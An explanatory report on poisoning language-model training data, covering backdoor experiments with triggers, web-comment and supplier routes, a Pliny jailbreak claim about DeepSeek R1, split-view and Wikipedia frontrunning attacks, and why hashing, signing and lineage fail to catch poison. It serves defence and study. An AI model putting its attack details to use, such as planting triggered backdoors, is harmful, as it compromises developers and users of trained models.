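# Detecting poisoned training data and tracking where it came from, and why storage and registry controls do neither

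## How does poisoned data get into a model?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour comes from the examples in its training data rather than from rules someone wrote. In pre-training, the first stage, the model trains on an enormous amount of general text, most of it from the public web, and adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) to predict each next token (a word or part of a word). Post-training then uses far smaller datasets to turn the text predictor into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) builds a small command-line agent from scratch using a typical post-training sequence: supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates sample replies; preference training, where it learns to favour one of two replies to the same request; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

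A training example takes a different form at each stage of training. In pre-training, it is a document, such as a web page or a source-code file. In supervised fine-tuning, it is a request with a reply. In preference training, it is a request, two replies and a label marking the preferred one. An attacker can poison a preference example just by switching the label to the other reply.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls poisoning sabotage when it aims only to make the model worse at its work, and subversion when it makes the model serve the attacker. Subversion ranges from mild forms, such as slanted political answers, to a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests in any situation. Most experiments plant something simpler,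 a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger can be a nonsense string that nobody types by accident or something ordinary like a folder name. Routine testing is unlikely to include it, so a backdoored model can pass every test its developer runs.

### One poisoned delivery

Suppose a company buys 50,000 question-and-answer pairs from a supplier to fine-tune an assistant, and someone at the supplier has planted 250 of them (0.5%). Each planted question contains the same odd phrase, and each planted answer complies with a request the assistant should refuse. The company signs the file on arrival, puts it in storage where nobody can alter it, runs it through a quality filter, and mixes what remains with other data for a training run. If the planted pairs pass the filter and the model learns from them, a customer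 who types the phrase months later could get the assistant to comply with a request it should refuse.

Provenance is where the pairs came from and who handled them: the supplier, the supplier's contractors, and whoever uploaded the file. Lineage is the linked record of sources and processing steps. It would show that this file, minus the rows the filter dropped, was used with certain other files in the training run that produced this model. A thoroughly poisoned dataset can still have a complete lineage. Detection means looking for the bad pairs in the dataset itself (data-level detection) or for planted behaviour in the trained model's answers or internals (a model audit).

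Data attribution starts with an observed behaviour and estimates which training examples caused it. People often confuse it with lineage because both seem to identify the data responsible. Lineage can show that all 250 pairs went into the run without showing that they had any effect. Attribution may identify the right pairs but still give no clue to who wrote them.

### Four ways in

Planting text on the open web requires the least access. The attacker publishes pages or posts comments before a crawler (a program that downloads web pages in bulk) collects them, or buys expired web addresses that a published dataset still lists. But the attacker cannot control which pages the developer keeps.

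An attacker has much better odds with a bought or shared dataset, because whoever obtains it intends to train on it. The example above used this route. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that there is less research on how practical this is than on web poisoning.

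An insider, or an intruder with an insider's password, can also write to the data pipeline directly. Banerjee and Aarne list insiders among the main threats, along with nation-states, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. The hypothetical attack that opens their report is less direct. Foreign operatives steal several engineers' credentials, use the access to learn how the company's data filters work, and then flood public code repositories with text that will get past the filters, so they never need to alter a stored file.

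The last route is synthetic data, which is training examples written by a model. Developers use a good deal of it. If an attacker has compromised the model that writes the examples, its output may pass on a planted trait even when the text looks harmless. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports that fine-tuning data could give models a liking for Ronald Reagan, for example, even after the experimenters had filtered out mentions of him. The attack worked on several unrelated families of models.

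### How few examples it takes

Before October 2025, studies of pre-training poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data. Under that assumption, large models look hard to poison, because even 0.1% of a modern training set is more text than most attackers could place. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every configuration with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

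Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. A model that learns this pattern shows a harmless behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger and normal prose otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the perplexity of the output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is, token by token. They counted a rise of 50 as visible degradation.

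The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, but the larger model's extra clean data did not protect it. A plausible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution.

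Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught Pythia, a half-trained open model, to switch from English to German on a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned samples used in training, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. The buyer of 50,000 pairs would therefore get little protection from mixing the delivery into a larger set of clean data.

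*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a case close to the supplier's. The fine-tuning set held 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) produced an attack that succeeded on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger and almost never without it. The supplier's saboteur would therefore probably need no more than 250 planted pairs in 50,000, and possibly fewer.

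Two gaps in the tests by Souly and colleagues limit what the figure of 250 means. They did not check whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the post-training that every commercial assistant goes through. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because further clean training slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor. They also tested only simple behaviours, and producing gibberish on cue is probably close to the easiest behaviour to teach.

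Hu and colleagues addressed both points a year later. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, poisoning only the pre-training data, and then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent produce a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. This standard is lenient but defensible, because a deployed agent gets many attempts.

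With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the malicious command on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing the word "anthropic", and on 10.5% when it was a rare string hidden in unrelated material. It almost never produced the command on prompts without a trigger. Success rose with model size in every configuration. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in prose, as if documenting software, worked far better than sample conversations that acted it out. For the file-path trigger, the success rates were 92.7% and 3.2%, respectively.

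But 0.1% of that dataset is about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using the rare-string trigger and a single training run, the backdoor barely survived, with success falling from 20.0% of prompts to 1.4%. They did not test the stronger file-path trigger at the lower dose, so its success rate there is unknown. Together with the earlier result, this suggests that 250 documents are enough only for the simplest backdoor, measured before post-training. A backdoor that is useful to an attacker and lasts into the finished product seems to need more, at least when it enters through pre-training.

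Whether post-training removes the effects of poisoning appears to depend on what behavior the poison teaches. Hu and colleagues found that preference training left their backdoor essentially intact. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training disabled the backdoor. Both used safety examples from the same public dataset. The likely explanation is that these examples teach polite refusal, which corrects the second backdoor because it concerned refusing harmful requests, but has little bearing on the first, which affected the choice of shell command. No one has tested this explanation directly.

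### From a comment box to a training set

The counts above assume that the poisoned documents are already in the dataset. For the web route that is a large assumption, because developers throw most of what they crawl away. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would make it through if an attacker used automated tools to post in public comment sections. Their method, HALFLIFE, splits the journey into stages and multiplies the odds:

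$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

For the first term, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web that many training sets draw on, and found comments on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced real comments in the archived pages with planted question-and-answer texts, averaging about 37 words, and ran the software that extracts plain text from web pages. The planted text survived 71.9% of the time. The third term is the share of pages that pass the curation steps of Dolma 3, an openly documented training set. Rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained, leaving 5.5% overall. The product of the three terms is 0.13%.

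That is not negligible compared with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. At those odds, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 random pages to poison 250. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 successful comments.

The estimate may be too high. It treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, but in a wider count by Graf and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of such pages accepted a comment without an account. The method also cannot detect spam protection that runs on the site's own server. To avoid doing harm, the researchers posted nothing on live websites and confirmed only that comments on their own test copies of WordPress, the most common platform for pages with comments, came through crawling and extraction. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

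The comparison with 250 documents is also inexact because the gibberish documents of Souly and colleagues each contained hundreds of tokens of poison, while a comment contains a few dozen words. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this on planted passages, random-character gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, while plain claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3%. An attacker who plants poison through comments would therefore do best with ordinary opinions.

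To test whether poisoning can shift a model's opinions, researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured, for instance, Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of tokens, the largest model's preference for the favoured name rose by 19 percentage points after pre-training. After clean fine-tuning, 2.6 points of that increase remained, and the larger models kept a smaller share of the increase than the small ones. Hu and colleagues found the reverse, with larger models retaining the poisoned behaviour better. The two experiments differ in the behaviour planted, how it was measured and the range of model sizes, and there is not yet a good account of which pattern a much larger model would follow.

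HALFLIFE can also rule out a route, such as using online advertisements to put poisoned text on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages. The slots fill only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's crawler does not do.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

The claim that someone has already backdoored a major commercial model is about DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, February 2025) reported that one prompt made R1 drop its safety rules. Pliny is the pseudonym of a well-known writer of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model around its restrictions) who had kept a public collection of them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The prompt told R1 to research what Pliny had written on the subject and then "liberate" itself.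 Figueroa and Pliny say this worked without a live internet connection, and they conclude that R1 must have learned the trick by training on the collection. Banerjee and Aarne repeat the story as an established case of a backdoor.

R1 may have been trained on the collection, but the evidence does not prove it. Figueroa and Pliny infer the training from the prompt's success. They report no control, such as the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's, and they do not show that the collection was in R1's training data. R1 might have learned who Pliny is from ordinary web text and played along, which would make this a plain jailbreak. Or it might have used search after all. A very similar attack by Pliny on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max did go through search. The technology news site The Stack quotes Pliny as saying that the attack "leverages their search tool" to bring in text planted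 online months earlier. A researcher at the security firm Cato Networks told the site that he would class it as indirect prompt injection, in which the model reads hostile instructions while answering and its parameters do not change.

Planted text that a chatbot finds through search is often mistaken for poisoned training data. Schneier's blog post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who put up a web page naming himself the best hot-dog eater in technology journalism and found leading chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. Figueroa and Pliny put the usual delay between planting text and seeing it in a newly trained model at around six months. A day is long enough for a search engine to pick up a page but far too short for a training run. Taking down such a page largely solves the problem, whereas poison that a model has trained on stays in its parameters after the source is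 gone.

Poison Fountain, a web service that became public in January 2026, targets training. It generates an endless supply of faulty code and text, which its makers ask website owners to pass to AI companies' crawlers. Futurism reported that its stated purpose is to damage machine intelligence as a threat to the human species, and that an anonymous source said its members work for major American AI companies. It plants no trigger and counts as sabotage in Banerjee and Aarne's terms.

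Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, checked a sample of the service's code by hand and found errors in 66.5% of it, yet 93.6% of the code passed a public curation pipeline, nearly the rate for real code. Getting the material collected is harder. Common Crawl stored 14 documents from the Poison Fountain feed in its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026. The only page confirmed to have reached a released training set came from another tool, Nepenthes, which traps crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense pages. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in two crawls from 2025, and Zhang and colleagues found one of them in FineWeb, a widely used pre-training dataset, after scanning more than 443 million documents. They did not train a model on any of this material, so its effect is unknown. The amount that AI companies have collected for themselves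 is also unknown because, unlike Common Crawl, they publish no index of what their crawlers take.

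## What do storage and registry controls prove?

The company that bought the 50,000 question-and-answer pairs signed the file on arrival and stored it where nobody could alter it. Both steps worked, but neither could have caught the 250 planted pairs. These controls compare a file with an earlier copy, and the company's earliest copy already contained the planted pairs.

### From one hash to a registry

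A hash function computes a short string, called a hash, from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one comma in one answer gives a completely different hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The company computes the hash when the delivery arrives, keeps it, and computes it again before training. If the two hashes match, the file has not changed since it arrived.

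An intruder who can write to the company's storage might replace the stored hash along with the file. A digital signature makes this detectable. The company signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching key that the company publishes. The intruder can compute a hash for an altered file but cannot sign it as the company without the secret key.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), sets out a procedure for signing large collections of files. It concerns models, but the same approach works for datasets, most of which also consist of many files. The producer hashes each file, lists every file with its hash in a manifest, puts the manifest into a standard form and signs it once. The recipient checks that signature, recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. If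 any hash doesn't match, the whole collection fails the check. If each file had only its own signature, somebody could replace one with last year's version, and its signature would still be valid.

Hashes and signatures reveal a change to a file after it has happened. Write-once storage prevents the change by accepting new files but rejecting any command to overwrite old ones. Corrections are therefore saved as new versions alongside the old ones. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with partner agencies in four countries, recommends saving even a cropped image as a new version, though it says some old material may need to be deleted.

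Multi-party approval guards against an insider who is authorised to add a new version. In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) describe Google's Binary Authorization for Borg, which stops any one person from changing production code alone. They concede that the idea carries over poorly to data. A colleague can read a code change, but reviewing a training set after every transformation may be infeasible. An approver who reads 100 random rows of the 50,000 has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one planted pair, and would still have to recognise it.

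A registry can check a dataset's signature on upload, reject files that the manifest does not list, and issue a version number. Google's internal catalogue gives every dataset version a unique identifier and stores its SHA-256 hash, so that a training job can refer to exact contents. CoSAI considers the registry's signature check useful for catching tampering within the registry's own systems, but of limited value to the person downloading the dataset, who should verify the signature anyway.

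When the delivery goes through these controls, the company hashes the file, planted pairs included, and signs the hash. The storage blocks changes to the planted pairs as well as to the other 49,750. Two employees approve the upload after seeing the supplier's name, the file size and a few dozen ordinary rows. The registry confirms the signature, and the hashes match on the day of the training run. All the checks pass, correctly, because this is exactly the file that the company received.

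Starting the protection earlier would help somewhat. CoSAI advises signing a model as soon as it exists, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. Similarly, the supplier's contractors could each sign their pairs on the day they wrote them, so that any later change would invalidate a signature. This wouldn't catch a contractor who planted the pairs, because that contractor would sign them too.

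### Three kinds of signed claim

CoSAI divides the statements that people sign into integrity claims, provenance claims and property claims. Each ends with the words "as attested by identity A". An integrity claim ties a file to a hash, a provenance claim gives the process and inputs that produced it, and a property claim can be about anything else, such as a test score. All of them could be true of the poisoned delivery:

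| Claim | Example for the 50,000 pairs | True of the poisoned file? |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The file had this hash when it arrived on March 3 | Yes |
| Provenance | Contractor team B wrote the pairs from question set C, and a script removed duplicates | Yes, if the saboteur belongs to team B |
| Property | The supplier's safety filter flagged none of the answers | Yes, if the filter missed the planted ones |

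Hashing, re-hashing and write-once storage support only the integrity claim. Multi-party approval adds a small property claim, that certain named people agreed to a change. A registry can store all three kinds of claim, but it automatically checks only the signature and the hash. It cannot verify that team B wrote the pairs.

A supplier could also sign a statement that its data contains no poison. In this case the statement would be false, but the signature would still verify, because a signature proves that whoever controls a certain key made a claim, not that the claim is true. CoSAI acknowledges this and leaves buyers to decide whose claims to believe and to trust a signer less after a false one. This gives a supplier with a reputation to protect good reason to be careful. It does little to deter a single saboteur on the supplier's staff, whose name may not appear in the claim and who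 may have left by the time anyone discovers the trigger.

Signed claims are more useful after something has gone wrong. If a customer accidentally discovers the trigger a year later, a supplier that signed the file cannot plausibly deny having delivered it, and the provenance claim narrows the search to team B.

### Poison before and after the hash

A hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes one attack that changes the data after that point and one that changes it before.

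Split-view poisoning changes the data after a dataset has been published as a list of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses and captions of about 400 million images, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, and that $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.02% of each of ten datasets and at least 0.79% of the most exposed one.

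The buyer of a domain controls only the images, since the captions stay fixed in the list. To test whether changing images alone is enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 of them (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of the dataset and trained an image-recognition model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. A variant meant to push a harmless picture over a safety filter's threshold for explicit content worked more than 90% of the time. The researchers also searched two of the datasets for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

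Hashes stop this attack. The publisher records $h = H(x)$ for each image $x$ when first collecting it, where $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256. Later, the user's software computes $H(x')$ for each downloaded image $x'$ and discards the image if the result differs from $h$. Six of the ten datasets added such hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. Two older datasets had already published hashes, but most of the popular download scripts never checked them.

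A strict hash check also rejects images that changed for harmless reasons. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. Site owners had resized or re-encoded the rest. The check would therefore discard about 62% of the available images. Perceptual hashes, which stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that produces the expected perceptual hash.

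Frontrunning comes before the hash. Training sets usually take Wikipedia from official snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, not from the live site. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit at a random time has little chance of being in a snapshot. But in 2022 the snapshot software copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikimedia published the starting time. An attacker could predict when it would reach article $i$ from the previous snapshot:

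$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the time at which the current snapshot starts, and the terms marked "prev" are the same times for the previous one. The predictions were mostly right to within about half an hour. Roughly a third of the edits that editors undo survive for more than an hour, so an attacker who edits just before the predicted time has a fair chance of getting the edit into the snapshot. Without making any edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that this would work for 6.5% of English articles, with a median of 8.2% across other languages and a maximum of 25.3%. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried this on a large scale, so the figure is better read as the odds for a given article than as the share of the encyclopedia that someone could poison. The estimate also allows only one attempt per article, and repeated attempts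 could raise the odds.

An editor may remove the text minutes later, but the snapshot keeps it. Any hash then computed from the snapshot is a hash of the poisoned version, so every user who checks it gets a match. Carlini and colleagues propose two defences based on timing. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them if moderators take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism ($1 - 2.5/24$). Or it could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before release, which would raise the share of vandalism they catch from 50% to 90%. Both defences rely on a person noticing the bad edit. In both frontrunning and the supplier's delivery, the poison is in place before anyone computes a hash, but nobody at the company reads the supplier's rows as Wikipedia's editors read their articles.

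Even the defence against split-view poisoning does little to protect a general web crawl, because there is no earlier copy that everyone agrees is clean, and ordinary pages constantly change for legitimate reasons.

### Valid attestations on malicious code

Signing can also fail when an attacker takes over the signing process. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 software packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, within about six minutes. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the security advisory, describes malware that steals cloud credentials and other access keys. The worm, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral. The attack targeted code rather than training data, but the TanStack packages carried valid attestations of the kind that CoSAI and Chaudhuri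 and colleagues want to extend to datasets.

SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) gives the fullest account of those attestations. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the project that sets the standard for them. In the attack it describes, the attackers first proposed a change to TanStack's code, as any outsider can. A misconfigured automatic check ran the proposed code with the project's own privileges, and the code planted files in a cache, a store of components that the project's automated jobs share. When the genuine release job started, it loaded the planted files, which read the job's temporary identity token from the machine's memory. With the token, the attackers could publish to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and obtain signatures as TanStack.

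The resulting attestations correctly named the build service, the code repository and the release job. Debian's *CVE-2026-45321* notes that the publishing workflow was unmodified. A check that the package came from the expected place would have passed.

According to several reports, the packages had met SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project disputes this. At Level 2, which npm's attestations reach, a hosted service builds the software and signs a record of what it did. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and prevent them from accessing signing secrets. A service that did so would have blocked the poisoned cache. The project has an interest in defending its standard, but the requirements it quotes do rule out the steps the attackers took. It also admits that Level 3 would not show whether the source code was malicious, and that the standard does not cover the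 misconfigured check that let the attackers in.

The case weakens CoSAI's argument, made eight months earlier, that attackers must compromise more than one party to hide their involvement, for example both the system that produces a file and the system that issues signatures. The TanStack attackers took over one job that the signing service trusted, which let them obtain signatures without breaking into the service itself.

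A company that filters and signs its training data in one automated job has the same weak point. Code hidden in a library that the job loads could add 250 pairs after the filter has run, and the job would sign the result with an accurate record of which filter it used. SLSA recommends two further measures for software that would also suit data. The first is to watch for odd events around the signing. Both release jobs that published the malicious packages ended with a failure status, and an alert on that could have exposed the attack within minutes. The second is to have an independent party repeat the build on separate machines and compare the output. If a filtering job always gives the same output for the same input, a second team could rerun it from the stored raw files, and extra pairs would make the hashes differ. Pairs already in the raw files would appear in both outputs, so the comparison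 would not reveal them.

### If the cryptography fails

All of this assumes that the mathematics behind hashes and signatures is secure, but it could be broken while a company still needs its records. A large enough quantum computer could be used to forge the signatures most widely used today, and someone might find a mathematical weakness sooner. The consequences for training data would depend on whether the hashes or the signatures fail.

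The security of a signed dataset depends on a hash function and a signature scheme. If someone could forge signatures, they could substitute a poisoned dataset and sign it in the supplier's name. If an attacker could create two files with the same hash, they could have a harmless one signed and deliver a poisoned one. Replacing a dataset that is already on record is harder, because the attacker must match the hash of a file someone else made. A weakness in encryption that only keeps messages secret would not affect signed datasets.

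A company has good reason to change signature schemes before the current one breaks, because it may have to show in 2030 what it trained on in 2026. The NSA recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training datasets. A company can re-sign its old manifests under a newer scheme, but should do so while it still trusts the old signatures. If it waits until forgery is practical, it will need other evidence that a file is genuine, such as a copy in write-once storage. Changing schemes would not stop the supplier's 250 pairs from getting through.

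### Protecting the logs and the filters

Lineage tracking and detection still need storage and registry controls. An intruder who can edit a lineage record could attribute the poisoned delivery to a different supplier, or delete the entry that links it to a training run. The record is also useless if it refers to a dataset by name and someone can change the data stored under that name, a weakness that Chaudhuri and colleagues describe as common in how developers store data. They count provenance as a protection only when an isolated system creates and signs the record as the work is done, so that later changes can be detected.

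The record also has to correspond to the right model. Banerjee and Aarne worry about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. Comparing hashes detects a swap once the model is finished. Swaps are much harder to detect during training, because the parameters change at every step and there is no fixed hash to compare against.

Detection depends on software that an attacker can also tamper with. Banerjee and Aarne describe two such attacks. In an algorithm swap attack, someone replaces the developer's data filter with a less accurate one. Checking the filter against a signed hash of the approved version would reveal the replacement. In an algorithm degradation attack, the attacker interferes while the developer is still building the filter, for instance by poisoning the examples it learns from. The developer then approves and signs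 the bad filter, so its hash matches in later checks, as with the file purchased from the supplier.

Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest canary tests, in which the developer mixes samples it knows to be bad into the incoming data and counts how many the filter catches. The test needs enough canaries to distinguish sabotage from chance. Suppose a filter normally catches 95% of such samples and sabotage has reduced this to 80%. With 10 canaries, the expected count falls from 9.5 to 8, which could easily be chance. With 200, it falls from 190 to 160, which is too large a drop to be chance. The developer also has to keep a list of the canaries and remove any that get through, so that they don't poison the model.

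A canary test measures a filter only on the kinds of poison that someone thought to include. A filter sabotaged to let through only poison containing the attacker's trigger phrase would pass. So would a filter that nobody had tampered with but that had never been good at spotting pairs like the supplier's. An insider who has seen the canaries can also make sure that a sabotaged filter still catches them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend splitting work on filters between teams so that few people understand the whole pipeline, though they accept that this slows the work and may make the filters worse. They report no trial of canary testing, so its value in a real pipeline is unknown.

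### Where infrastructure security ends

The literature does not cleanly separate protecting files, recording their history and looking for poison. Banerjee and Aarne sort defences into four approaches: infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing, and AI control, which means monitoring and restricting a model in use in case it is compromised. They put write-once storage and approvals under infrastructure security, but they also put lineage and provenance there, in the form of logs of every transformation and metadata on where each item came from. Their summary, however, lists auditable records of the data's origin under data auditing.

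The US intelligence community's data lexicon, as quoted by NSA, defines integrity more broadly, as the degree to which people can trust data because of its "provenance, pedigree, lineage" and its conformance with rules. The narrower meaning, that nobody has unexpectedly changed the data, appears only in a second sentence about data in transit. Under the broad definition, a file that matches its recorded hash but has no known author has poor integrity.

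There are practical reasons for grouping storage and registry controls with detection and lineage tracking. The same engineers often run the storage and the logs. A signed provenance claim is both a security control and a piece of lineage, so a registry that collects such claims has started to record lineage, even if its hash checks alone do not. Carlini's defence against split-view poisoning also overlaps with detection, since comparing hashes removes poisoned images, provided that someone hashed the clean ones first.

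Still, each kind of work can succeed without another. The company could keep the purchased file unchanged for ten years without knowing who wrote it. It could record exactly who wrote it, but in a spreadsheet that anyone can edit. It could also find and delete all 250 pairs without any record of who wrote the file or whether it had changed. A budget or an organisation chart may reasonably group storage with lineage, but a passed hash check is no reason to skip tracing lineage or looking for poison. NSA's definition is broad, but it tells buyers to do the tasks separately, checking a dataset for malicious material before they take it in and signing it when they do.

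## How is the path of training data recorded?

The company can prove that the supplier's file has not changed since it arrived, but it needs a lineage record to find out which models were trained on the file.

### A graph of files, steps and people

A lineage record is a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Moreau and Missier (2013) set out the usual vocabulary in *PROV-DM*, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a web page. An activity, such as a filtering job, takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for an entity, an activity or another agent's work.

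The arrows have fixed names. For the supplier's file, the record would include these:

- The filtering job *used* the delivered file.
- The filtered file *wasGeneratedBy* the filtering job.
- The filtered file *wasDerivedFrom* the delivered file.
- The delivered file *wasAttributedTo* the supplier.
- The filtering job *wasAssociatedWith* the engineer who started it.
- Contractor team B *actedOnBehalfOf* the supplier.

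Each arrow from a file points back towards its origins. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the same terms fit the logs of common machine-learning tools, so a company can combine records from several of them.

Because an entity has fixed aspects, changing one of them can produce a new entity. In Moreau and Missier's example, a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge can be two entities. A dataset before and after cleaning is likewise two entities, even if the engineers keep the file name. A graph that identifies datasets only by name would wrongly show both as one point.

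An output also does not necessarily derive from everything used to make it. If a painter mixes paint that never reaches the canvas, the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, if the filter drops all 250 planted pairs, the filtered file still derives from the delivery but not from those pairs. A graph with one point per file cannot show this difference.

### One web page on its way to a training batch

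When a crawler downloads a web page, the log needs to record the address, the time of the download and a hash of the page, because the page may later change. It also needs an identifier that stays with the document through later steps. Each of the 3.4 billion documents in the open Dolma dataset has one. TensorFlow's catalogue lists it alongside the text, the source and the dates the document was created and added.

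Extraction software strips out the page's menus and code and keeps the plain text. The company should log the software's version and settings, and a hash of the result. From this point, the record usually no longer identifies commenters, because it treats their comments as part of the page's text and attributes them to the website.

Deduplication removes repeated text. If five sites carry the same recipe, the software may keep the first site's copy and delete the other four. The company should log which copies it deleted and which one it kept. Otherwise, if the second site turns out to be malicious, a search for that site will find nothing, even though its text is still in the dataset under the first site's name. Developers also deduplicate by paragraph and by sentence, as *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) describes. The document then stays in the dataset with pieces missing, and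 the log has to list the missing pieces.

For filtering, the company should log each document's scores, the thresholds and the version of the filter. Dolma's toolkit makes this fairly easy because, according to Dolma's documentation, it first tags documents or passages with properties such as language and toxicity, and later removes text based on the tags. A company that keeps the tags can see why the recipe passed. It should also keep the rejected documents' identifiers, so that if someone has sabotaged the filter, it can compare the old decisions with those of a repaired filter.

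Mixing combines the web text with books, code and other sources in chosen proportions. Developers may repeat the sources they value most, so the log should include the number of copies as well as the proportions. If a source appears four times, the model trains on any poisoned page in it four times.

Tokenising turns the text into a sequence of numbers, and identifiers are most often lost at this step. Xue (2026) found in *OriginBlame* that the normal output of Datatrove, a widely used data-processing library, preserved the boundaries between documents but no information about their authors. Xue describes the same loss in Megatron-LM, another common tool. Dolma's toolkit avoids it by writing a second file with each document's start and end positions, identifier and original location.

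Packing complicates the search further. To avoid wasting computation on short documents, developers join them end to end and cut the row into sequences of equal length, 2,000 tokens in *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (2025). If the recipe is 900 tokens long and starts 1,500 tokens into a sequence, its first 500 tokens end that sequence and the other 400 begin the next. Xue's software can still find it, because it stores the token count $n_j$ of every document in order. Document $i$ then starts at position

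$$s_i = \sum_{j<i} n_j$$

This works only while the order stays the same. Deleting one entry would shift every later position, so the software marks withdrawn documents instead of removing them from the index.

Shuffling comes last, though some of it happens during tokenising. Dolma's tokeniser opens several files at once, reads an equal share of documents from each, shuffles the documents and writes them out. The training program may then shuffle the packed sequences again. If the company logs the random seeds, the file order and the batch size, it can work out that the recipe was in, say, batch 41,200, without storing a list of every batch.

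That calculation assumes the run went as planned. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that training is often a series of improvised steps that no central configuration records. Because restarting is expensive, many training libraries also let engineers "sideload" new data into a run already in progress. The log should therefore come from the running job, not its configuration file. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) argues that current pipelines have no principled way to determine what happened to each example, and proposes a system that records this during training.

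### Recording who wrote the synthetic data

A synthetic example comes from a model and a prompt rather than a web address. Its record should include the exact version of the model, the full prompt with any standing instructions and documents, and the settings that control randomness. If the company later learns that the model was compromised, it can use these records to find everything the model wrote. Reading the examples may not reveal the problem, since they can look harmless.

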